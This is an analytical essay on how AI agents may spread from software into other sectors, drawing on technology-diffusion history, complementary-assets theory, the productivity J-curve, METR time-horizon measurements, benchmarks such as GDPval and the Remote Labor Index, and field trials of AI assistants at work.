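Software engineers make the agents they use, so the computer industry is a closer parallel than the factories that bought motors. Esposito and Zhang used census data on American employers to test whether business activity in the computing era was concentrated in the industries that produced the technology. In 66 of 84 industries, firms that appeared in 1977 or later held more than a quarter of employment by 1998, and in 43 they held more than two-fifths. New firms were common well outside computing. This is loose evidence about how computing spread, because firms open and close in every era, and the figures include new firms whether or not they used computers.

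Their data on automation show that employment at established firms was already lagging in the early years of the personal computer in industries whose jobs were more exposed to automation, judging by patents from the 1980s. By 1982, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with a shortfall of about 5% of the industry's 1978 workforce. The technology therefore seems to have affected the industries that used it soon after it affected its makers. But the researchers assigned exposure in retrospect, and their estimates for 1998 are too imprecise to show whether the pattern lasted.

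### Adoption lags across countries

Records for individual sectors are scarce, but there is a long record of technologies reaching some countries much later than others. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, including ones for transport, telecommunications, electricity, steel and health care.

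Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew afterward. In their model, a country that has just begun to use tractors gains a lot from each new version, and the gains shrink as versions accumulate. They could therefore estimate when a country started from how sharply its curve of use over time bends. This method gave precise and plausible estimates for about two-thirds of the country–technology pairs with enough data.

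The average lag was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, so the acceleration began long before digital technology.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Lags were about 1.1% shorter for each later year of invention, which compounds to a 67% reduction over a century. Electricity took 49 years on average, personal computers 14 and the internet 6. But some recent technologies were slow. Solar power, which they date to 1954, took 56 years.

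Some of the apparent acceleration arises because the data end in 2023. Fourth-generation mobile networks have an average lag of two years, but they were introduced in 2009, so no lag longer than 14 years could appear. Countries that get them after 2023 will raise the average.

The trend still gives some reason to expect agents to reach sectors that adopt late sooner than computers did, and agents also run on computers and networks that most offices already have. The size of the effect is hard to carry over from countries to sectors, because a poor country may lack the money or power supply for a technology, while a hospital in a rich country may have both and still be waiting for a regulator or an insurer.

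### Generative AI on the same clock

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly survey working Americans on whether they use generative AI for their jobs. Esposito and Zhang compare the results with official surveys that asked the same question about computers and the internet. They measure time from each technology's first usable product, which they take to be the mass-market computers of 1977, the commercial internet of 1995 and OpenAI's GPT-2 language model of February 2019. The last column below starts instead from the product that made the technology standard, which they identify as the IBM PC of 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

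| Technology | Workers using it on the job | Years from first usable product | Years from mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 25% in 1984 | 7 | 3 |
| Personal computer | 46% in 1993 | 16 | 12 |
| Internet | 16% in 1997 | 2 | – |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 | – |
| Generative AI | 33% in mid-2024 | 5 | under 2 |
| Generative AI | 45% in the second quarter of 2026 | 7 | 3½ |

Generative AI spread faster than the personal computer, measured from either starting point. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that AI has spread faster than the PC, but very unevenly. In some countries more than half the population uses it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10% do.

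The comparison with the internet depends almost entirely on the starting date. Counting from GPT-2, AI took about as long as the internet to reach the same level of adoption. Appel and colleagues, citing earlier work by Bick and the same co-authors, say that the internet needed around five years to reach levels that AI reached in two. Starting from GPT-2 probably makes adoption look slower than it was, because few office workers could have done anything with that model. Starting from ChatGPT makes it look faster, because that leaves out the years when the technology existed but was hard to use. The record for electricity includes such years.

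Every long comparison depends on a starting date that researchers choose after they know what the technology became. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the electric era from 1894 but acknowledge that it could begin with the Pearl Street power station in 1882. Their rule of 1% use in the median sector treats electricity and computers alike, but the threshold is still a choice. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a 1973 General Motors prototype and get an average lag of 37 years. Americans were driving battery-powered cars around 1900, and counting from then would roughly triple the lag.

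Possible start dates for agents include the releases of GPT-2, ChatGPT and, in February 2025, Claude Code. Counting from Claude Code's release, agents are less than two years old, an age at which electricity and computers barely appeared in the statistics. A forecast that a sector will adopt agents "as fast as the internet" needs a stated start date.

### Shallow use and missing failures

A worker who asks a chatbot to polish one email a week counts as a user in these surveys. Companies appear further behind than their employees. By October 2026, 24% of American businesses with employees used AI in some part of their work, according to census data that Esposito and Zhang cite, compared with 45% of workers a few months earlier. The gap is not an exact measure of depth of use, because the business survey counts a shop with three employees and a bank with thousands as one firm each. The business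 share was 10% in October 2025 and 17% the following month, but these figures are not directly comparable because the Census Bureau had switched from asking about AI in producing goods and services to asking about any business function.

There was a similar gap between trying hybrid corn and relying on it. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all of their corn with hybrid seed the first time, and new adopters started with larger shares only late in the seed's spread. The share of farmers who had tried hybrid seed was therefore higher than the share of corn acreage planted with it. Similarly, the share of survey respondents who use AI is probably higher than the share of work that AI does. The gap is probably even larger for work done by agents, since the surveys count all generative AI.

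Differences in how heavily countries use a technology can persist after they have all adopted it. Fink and colleagues estimate that after adopting a technology, developing economies use it about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for the newer ones. It seems to have closed for newer mobile networks, but those figures count people within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Comin and Hobijn found that S-shaped curves fit poorly once the data include how heavily each adopter uses a technology. The amount each adopter uses can keep growing even after the share of adopters levels off, as it must by 100%.

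Some evidence suggests that AI use broadens as it becomes more common. Appel and colleagues found that countries with less use of Claude per person concentrated more on coding, which made up over half of conversations in India and about a third worldwide. In countries with more use, education, science and business made up a larger share. If countries pass through the same stages at different times, coding is an early phase of a wider spread, which fits the view that it previews how AI will spread to other sectors. But India has a large software industry, and the figures cover only one company's chatbot, so the differences between countries may not reflect stages of adoption.

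The historical record also omits technologies that failed. Fink and colleagues deliberately studied only major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Jovanovic and Rousseau chose electricity and computing because of their importance, and Griliches chose hybrid corn partly because it was a major, well-recorded development. The average lag in such a sample measures how long a technology takes to arrive, given that it does arrive. It can't provide the probability that agents will stall in, say, medicine, and it makes it look as if every sector will adopt them sooner or later.

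The best evidence on stalling in these studies comes from successful technologies whose adoption stopped at a low ceiling in some places. Hybrid corn spread to all of Iowa's corn acreage but levelled off at about half of Louisiana's. Griliches thought such ceilings could rise if breeders produced better hybrids or the market for corn improved. Agent adoption that has levelled off in a sector could likewise start growing again when a more reliable model makes it worthwhile to delegate work that was previously too risky.

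## Complementary assets and why they slow adoption

Complementary assets are the things a firm needs besides a technology in order to profit from it. Without them, even a technology that works can spread slowly. Hybrid corn reached the South late because someone first had to breed seed for southern conditions, and farms waited decades for electricity because they had no power lines. For AI agents, these assets include usable data, access to the firm's systems, skilled staff and procedures for reviewing work. If software teams already had them and most offices have to build them, how fast other sectors adopt agents will depend on their own preparation as well as on better models.

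### Who profits from an invention

The economist David Teece introduced the idea of complementary assets in 1986 to explain why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. Someone has to manufacture, sell and service an invention, and if it is easy to copy, the profits tend to go to companies that already do those things well. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of Teece's 1986 article, gives the CAT scanner as a classic example. The British company EMI introduced its scanner to the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. IBM used unremarkable components in its personal computer and still shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984, while MITS, which had made the first personal computer, faded away.

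Teece classifies complementary assets by how much they and the innovation depend on each other. Generic assets, such as the ordinary factory equipment that can make running shoes, serve many purposes. With specialised assets, the dependence runs mainly one way. Container shipping needed trucks, for example, but truckers could cheaply switch back to other loads. With cospecialised assets, the dependence runs both ways, as it did between Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops equipped to fix it.

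A firm can usually buy generic assets on the market, but it can't recover the money it spends on specialised assets if the innovation fails. Companies therefore have little reason to build specialised assets before one design becomes standard. Agent products still change every few months, so offices have a reason to put off reorganising their work around any of them.

Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, extended the argument to general-purpose technologies and said AI might become one. Since much AI software is free to copy, a firm that wants to profit from it needs plenty of good data and a distinct product. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) makes the same case for companies that use AI, arguing that once competing models are interchangeable, the advantage goes to whoever controls the assets that connect a model to the business.

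These arguments are about who profits, but they also apply to adoption. A firm without the complementary assets gains little from an agent, so it has little reason to use one heavily until it acquires them.

### Computers and reorganised work

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) tested a similar idea on computers in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*. They used firm-level data to study three changes: investment in information technology, the reorganisation of work, and new products and services. The three were complements. Firms that had more of one tended to want more of the others, and each did more for productivity where the others were present. Firms that made these changes also tended to employ more skilled workers.

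The result suggests that firms which only bought computers should have expected less from them. But the data cannot show that a badly run firm would have gained by copying the whole package, because good managers may buy computers, reorganise work and hire well all at once, and succeed partly for other reasons.

The reorganisation probably cost more than the computers. Later work by Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, also from 2002, found that investors valued a dollar of computer equipment at as much as $11.80. The standard error is about $4, but even the low end of the range is far above a dollar. One explanation is that the equipment came with training, new procedures and custom software that don't appear on a balance sheet.

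### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this hidden investment distorts productivity statistics. While a firm builds the complements, the statistics include the staff time it spends but not the asset it creates. Once the asset starts to raise output, the statistics include the extra output but not the asset that helped produce it.

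Suppose an insurance office has 100 staff, each of whom handles claims worth 1 unit of output a year. In year 1, ten of them stop handling claims and prepare the office for agents by tidying records and writing down procedures. In year 2 they go back to claims, and the preparation adds 11 units of output, which makes up for the 10 units lost in year 1 and gives a 10% return. For simplicity, the preparation is useless after year 2, and the agents cost nothing to run.

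| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handling claims | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Staff preparing for agents | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Output that the statistics count | 100 | 90 | 111 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Output including the preparation | 100 | 100 | 111 |
| Inputs including the preparation | 100 | 100 | 111 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises to 11% above its starting point, although the office's efficiency never changes. At a 10% rate of return, 11 units next year are worth 10 now, so the dip and the rise cancel out. If the preparation had added 20 units instead, part of the rise would be a real gain. If it had added nothing, there would have been a dip but no rise. The year 1 figures are the same in all three cases, so whether a firm is investing wisely or wasting its time can't be judged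 from a disappointing first year.

For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors calculate how much growth the statistics miss for each type of equipment:

missing growth = (λ/z − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of the stock)

Here z is the price of a unit of equipment, λ is its value to the firm once installed, including the hidden investment that goes with it, and s is spending on the equipment as a share of output. If λ/z is 3, s is 2%, and investment in the equipment grows by 30% a year while the stock of it grows by 10%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points. They overstate it when investment grows more slowly than the stock, and are accurate when the two grow at the same rate.

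The dip can last a long time. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate in *The Productivity J-Curve* that counting the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software would raise American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017, forty years after the first mass-market computers. Productivity statistics are therefore likely to be slow to show whether agents have taken hold in a sector.

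Direct evidence of a J-curve for generative AI is weak. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, studied 809 American financial institutions and estimated that adopting generative AI lowered a bank's return on equity by 4.28 percentage points, with a larger fall at small banks. Kikuchi attributes the fall to the early costs of a J-curve. But the study inferred adoption from keywords in securities filings, and the estimated fall is more than a third of American banks' typical return on equity, which seems too large to be explained by the cost of introducing new software. Interest rates also rose sharply and several regional banks failed during the period. The study covers only the fall in returns, not the later rise that a J-curve predicts.

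The J-curve is one reason forecasters can expect very capable AI soon and still expect it to change the economy slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes both expectations to "economic skeptics".

### What an agent needs in a workplace

Suppose a property manager wants an agent to return deposits to tenants who move out. The agent needs the lease and inspection report in a form it can read, an account in the bookkeeping program with permission to prepare refunds, and the firm's rules on what counts as damage, including the unwritten exceptions that everyone in the office knows. Someone also has to be able to notice a wrong deduction, and someone has to answer to the tenant if it goes through.

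*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, recommends much the same list. It says a firm should name an owner for each agent, map the work, including handovers and exceptions, and decide which systems the agent may use, which actions need approval, and who handles quality checks and incidents. The map is meant to keep the firm from automating work it has misunderstood.

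Software teams had most of these complementary assets before agents arrived. Git, the most widely used version control system (software that records changes to code), dates from 2005. Teams wrote automated tests and introduced code review to catch human mistakes. In Teece's terms, these were generic assets, and teams had already paid for them for other reasons.

| What the agent needs | Software team | Typical office |
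|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable records | One repository with the code and its history | Email, scans, spreadsheets, separate databases and people's memories |
| Permission to act | Can edit a separate copy, with release as a later step | Accounts belong to individuals, and changes often take effect at once |
| Written procedures | Build scripts, style guides and tests that define correct behaviour | Manuals for the routine cases, habit for the exceptions |
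| People able to review | Code review is part of the job | Managers check some work, often by sampling |
| Someone answerable | The developer who approves the change | Clear within a department, less clear between departments |

Workplaces vary. Many software projects have few tests and no record of the reasons for past decisions, while finance departments often have strict approval rules and a clear record of who authorised what. A typical office probably lacks usable records and a safe place for an agent to try things more than it lacks managers to take responsibility for mistakes.

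*Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026), a case study of one company, found that the state of the data, not demand for AI, determined where the company could start. Its data were spread across more than 100 connected systems. Appel and colleagues point out that an agent rewriting part of a program can find the rest of the code in the repository, whereas an agent planning how to sell to an important client may need facts that only the salespeople know.

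Appel and colleagues' data on businesses that build Claude into their own software suggest how much access to information matters. Across tasks, 1% more input to the model goes with only 0.38% more output, so a task with twice as much input as another has output only about 30% longer on average. These customers pay for every token they send, so they have reason to leave out unnecessary text, and long outputs tend to come from complex tasks. Appel and colleagues conclude that access to information may limit complex uses more than the model's ability does. However, length is a crude measure of complexity, and some models do worse with very long inputs, which would be a limit of the model rather than of the firm's access to information.

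One missing item can be enough to block a task. If an office had a 70% chance of having each of the five items in the table, independently of the others, 17% of offices would have all five. At 95% each, 77% would. The actual difference would be smaller, because well-organised offices tend to have several of the items at once, but modest differences in preparation between sectors could still produce large differences in how much work they can hand over to agents.

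### Can agents build their own complements?

An agent, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the preparation itself. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might speed its own diffusion by working out how it can be used in new settings, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies.

The property manager's agent could extract the terms of old leases from scanned contracts into a table. It could write a connector, a small program that passes data between the table and the bookkeeping software, and draft a procedure by comparing past refunds with the inspection reports. The table and connector could then be reused for the agent's next job, such as sending rent reminders. Because each task reduces the preparation needed for the next, adoption could accelerate within a firm without any improvement in the model.

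Cheaper preparation also lets smaller firms adopt agents. In the earlier calculation, delegating a routine non-disclosure agreement gained 4 units, so a legal department that spent 2,000 units on preparation would need 500 agreements to recover the cost. If the agent did half of the preparation at negligible cost, 250 would be enough. The same help in the insurance example would halve the dip in year 1, and the office would gain overall, because an investment of 5 would return 11.

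Agents are already doing this kind of work. Data analysis has become a larger share of Claude Code use, and Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", reusable written instructions for complex workflows. People write skills because agents can follow them, and a skill is close to a cospecialised asset, since it is worth much less without an agent to use it. But many Codex users are developers, and these figures don't measure how many hours of preparation agents save, which the argument depends on.

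Some preparation is hard to delegate to agents. An agent can draft a permission policy, but a person has to grant the access, and an agent can't take responsibility for a wrong refund. Someone also has to explain undocumented exceptions before an agent can write them down. An agent's cleanup of records is also hard to check. If it merges the files of two tenants with the same name, the mistake may stay hidden until one of them receives the other's deposit. Agents will therefore probably reduce the work of preparing records and connectors much more than the work of arranging permission and accountability. They would speed up adoption most in sectors where messy data are the main obstacle.

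### Cheap trials

Trying an agent costs much less than rebuilding a factory around electric motors. According to *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), generative AI spread quickly after 2022 because firms usually didn't need specialists or a system for feeding it data. The main constraint was managerial, because someone had to redesign the work, train the staff and see the change through. Firms using AI that senses the physical world, such as camera systems, also needed equipment on site, which made even buying a finished product difficult.

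The growth of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, shows that firms can go well beyond a trial. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its token output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output grew nearly fourfold among firms that had adopted it between January 2024 and June 2025, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers using it more. Use was spread across job functions, and early-career workers sent the most messages.

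Nearly all of this, however, was conversation rather than work by agents. An employee using a chatbot supplies the records, permission and review by hand, by pasting in the relevant facts and then acting on the response. A firm that wants an agent to act on its own has to provide all three in advance. Low-cost trials are therefore better evidence that adoption can spread quickly than that autonomy can.

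Prior investment seems to have mattered even for the chat product. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among American public companies, adopters were larger and more valuable than other firms and spent more on research and on selling and administration. Economists often use these kinds of spending as rough measures of investment in knowledge and organisation. The pattern fits the complementary-assets explanation, but large firms are also the natural customers for an enterprise product, and some firms counted as non-adopters may use a competitor's.

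The price of AI seems to matter less. Appel and colleagues found that among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with only 0.29% less use, so a 10% price cut might raise use by about 3%. Computing tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks and still dominated usage. The estimate is preliminary and comes from businesses that already had programmers to build Claude into their products, but it suggests that cheaper models alone won't raise AI use in sales departments to the level of software teams.

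### Firms without old systems

New firms can avoid the problem of old systems. A company founded in 2026 can keep its records in one place, give its agents accounts from the first day and write its procedures for them. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Koning, which found that startups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms.

The same study found that these startups employ proportionally more engineers. They may be succeeding because they bring the habits of software teams, which would be evidence that complements matter. Startups also lack the customers, reputation and years of records that established firms have. Teece's examples suggest that such assets can determine which firms win a market, as when EMI had the better claim to the scanner but lost the market to others.

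New firms are therefore likely to speed up diffusion most in sectors where customers switch easily and newcomers don't need a licence, such as marketing or bookkeeping for small businesses. Elsewhere they may take a long time to have much effect, since the new firms of the computing era had two decades to build their large share of employment.

### Evidence that would count against the argument

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI and productivity, warns managers not to assume that AI is to blame for disappointing results, since the organisation may be at fault. This advice is sensible, but it makes the theory of complementary assets hard to refute, because an enthusiast can attribute any failure to poor preparation. Forecasters who rely on the theory should say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

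Johnston and colleagues reason that if only the model's ability mattered, people would use Codex in similar ways wherever it was available, and they don't. But usage may also differ because organizations such as software companies and hospitals want different things from it. Comparing similar firms with different levels of preparation would be more informative, such as two accounting firms of the same size, one with orderly digital records and one with paper records. If the second came to delegate as much as the first just as quickly, records would not be the constraint.

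The timing of adoption can also help show whether weak models or missing complements held a sector back. Firms need months to reorganise work and agree on who may approve what, so if agent use in poorly prepared sectors jumped within weeks of a better model's release and stayed high, the earlier models had probably been too weak. If use rose gradually, and first in firms that had prepared, missing complements would be the better explanation.

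Researchers can also control for complementary assets by supplying them. If an agent has every document, login and instruction that an office task requires and still fails, a lack of preparation can't be the reason.

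## Tests of agents on work outside software

Benchmarks supply the records, access and instructions that a task needs, so they test only an agent's ability. If agents did as well on tests of legal or design work as on coding tests, something other than ability would have to explain why the software industry uses them most. Agents now match professionals on many self-contained office tasks but still fail most freelance design and multimedia projects.

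### METR's time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

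P = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which P is 50%), and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. On the tasks METR used in 2025, β averaged about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

A 40-hour horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The agent is also not necessarily dependable on tasks of that length. With β at 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours and a 95% horizon of about 80 minutes. The last figure is an extrapolation, because measuring very high success rates would take many more short tasks than METR has.

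The best models now have a 50% time horizon of about one working week, up from nearly five hours around the start of 2026. This means they succeed about half the time on tasks that take people about a week. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models at that level and puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months.

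METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its previous set of tasks, and most of the human times for the new, longer tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

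The same proportional increase in time horizon can be much harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If difficulty also levels off over some range of task lengths in other kinds of work, agents in a sector could improve rapidly at first and then slow down.

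METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with thorough instructions and success criteria that a program can check. The headline time horizon therefore mainly measures agent autonomy in software, the lead sector.

### Other kinds of work on the same scale

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming were all between about 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface, as most office workers do, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

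METR put computer use about two years behind coding. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take about 23 months at four months each. Tesla's self-driving software was doubling the distance between failures only about every 20 months, and at that rate the same gap would take more than nine years to close. A sector's growth rate therefore matters at least as much to a forecast as how far it currently trails coding.

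These estimates are rough because many benchmarks had no recorded human times, and METR had to assume that β was 0.6 where it had only an overall score. Computer use was the only domain with very short horizons, so the data could not show whether weak domains usually catch up. METR also noted that the benchmarks covered almost none of the skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

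Part of the gap in computer use came from inaccurate mouse clicks, which OSWorld's developers found in 75% of failures on their benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, people took a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Yet the same generation of systems could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read, so coding is ahead of some kinds of work and behind others.

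METR's November update also tested tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trainability explanation for coding's lead predicts these weak results, since research ideas are hard to score automatically. But METR had too few such tasks to estimate a trend.

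Even inside AI companies, real tasks are harder than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents perform on the work of the company's own researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (the software that runs finished models).

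*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal time horizons from OpenAI and Google with horizons projected onto METR's scale from a general index of model ability. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, so the projections would be roughly nine hours and six hours.

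The comparison mixes different tasks, and employees' requests often depend on background that METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks. Still, much of the gap between coding benchmarks and real office work also exists between coding benchmarks and real coding. A forecaster who compares METR's time horizon with an agent's record in a real law firm will therefore exaggerate software's lead.

### Benchmarks of professional work

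*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks of digital work outside coding. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output, with 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote in Excel. In another, a supervisor at an investigation firm writes up an insurance claim. A task takes professionals about seven hours on average. Expert judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

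In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). The tasks are tidier than real office work because the agent can find all the necessary facts in the prompt, in its files or on the web. About 5% of the tasks ask for a forecast of a period that has since passed, so a model can look up what happened.

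APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, simulates office work with more clutter. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks. In one, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, and the file system also holds another client's papers and privacy laws from outside Europe. An AI model checks each answer against a list of facts it should contain. The best score was 24% in January 2026 and rose to 30% a month later with Claude Opus 4.6.

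Experts need about two hours for an APEX-Agents task, far less than for a GDPval task, yet agents did much worse on APEX-Agents. Part of the reason may be the clutter in APEX-Agents, which is closer to what an agent would find in a real office. But Mercor also used AI models to make the tasks harder, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from realism.

The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers on the site Upwork to complete, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and web applications. According to Epoch AI, it has 240 projects in 23 domains, totaling more than 6,000 hours of work. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200, though a few very long projects raise the average to 29 hours. Human judges compare the AI's files with the freelancer's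 and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

| Benchmark | Work | Average human time | Grading | First best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | 47.6% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting, corporate law | 2 hours | AI model with a checklist | 24% (January 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |
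| Remote Labor Index | Freelance design, video, audio, data and web projects | 29 hours | People compare the AI's work with a professional's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (2026) |

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reported first scores close to zero. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The earliest agents had one hour per project and little of the right software, whereas the later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. Some of the rise therefore comes from better testing conditions, but Claude Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same setup.

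Even at a 15.8% success rate, delegating projects to agents may not save money. Each Fable 5 attempt had a budget of $150. If every attempt used all of it, one acceptable project would cost about $950, while the average client paid the freelancer about $600. The true cost is lower because many attempts stop before the limit, and a client could reduce it further by sending agents only the kinds of project they do well. But the calculation leaves out the time needed to find the one acceptable result in six.

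These projects are hard to check, even for a machine. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it agreed with people about earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. To see this, a reviewer had to open the file in the right program and inspect it, which agents do badly. In design work, this weakness both lowers an agent's success rate and makes its work harder to check.

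The Remote Labor Index also shows that the time-horizon method does not suit every kind of work. The method fits a logistic curve on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. In the index, models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. Models still fail at transcribing a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecast such as "agents will handle week-long projects by next year" therefore has no clear meaning for freelance work of this sort.

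Each test has its own difficulty and its own standard for success, so these scores can't be used to rank sectors or be compared with agents' scores on SWE-bench. Across the tests, however, agents do well when the product is text or a spreadsheet and the necessary information is supplied, worse when they must sift through irrelevant files, and worst when the product is visual or audible. Tasks within a single occupation can differ in the same ways, so an architect might delegate the written specification to an agent long before the drawings.

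### Trials with real workers

Trials that compare workers who have AI with workers who don't are closer to how firms use AI than benchmarks, which compare a model alone with a person alone. The main trials so far have studied assistants that suggest text or code, so they are better evidence of the value of using AI at work than of how well agents work unsupervised.

The best-known study outside software is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It covers 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that gradually gave them an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The rollout was not randomised, but the researchers could compare workers before and after they got the assistant, and with others who were still waiting for it. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The gains were much larger for new and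 less skilled workers, while the most experienced became slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon and three co-authors, reports a randomised trial in general office work, covering 7,137 workers at 66 firms. A random group received an AI tool built into the email, meeting and writing software they already used. In the second half of the six-month trial, the 80% of that group who used the tool spent about two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of work that people did. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but shortening meetings or dividing work differently requires colleagues to change as well. The results fit the theory of complementary assets, though six months may be too short for firms to reorganise.

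Trials in software have not found consistently larger gains than those in customer support. In a controlled experiment that Bhati describes, developers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot built a small web server in 55.8% less time. Gains were smaller in field trials on everyday work, where developers with Copilot submitted about 13–22% more sets of code changes per week at Microsoft and about 8–9% more at Accenture. Support staff gained about as much from an assistant as Microsoft's developers did, although issues resolved and code changes submitted are different measures. If the size of the gain from assistants decided the order of adoption, customer support should have adopted AI about as early as software.

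In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. The trial covered a small group working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show how AI affects average developers today.

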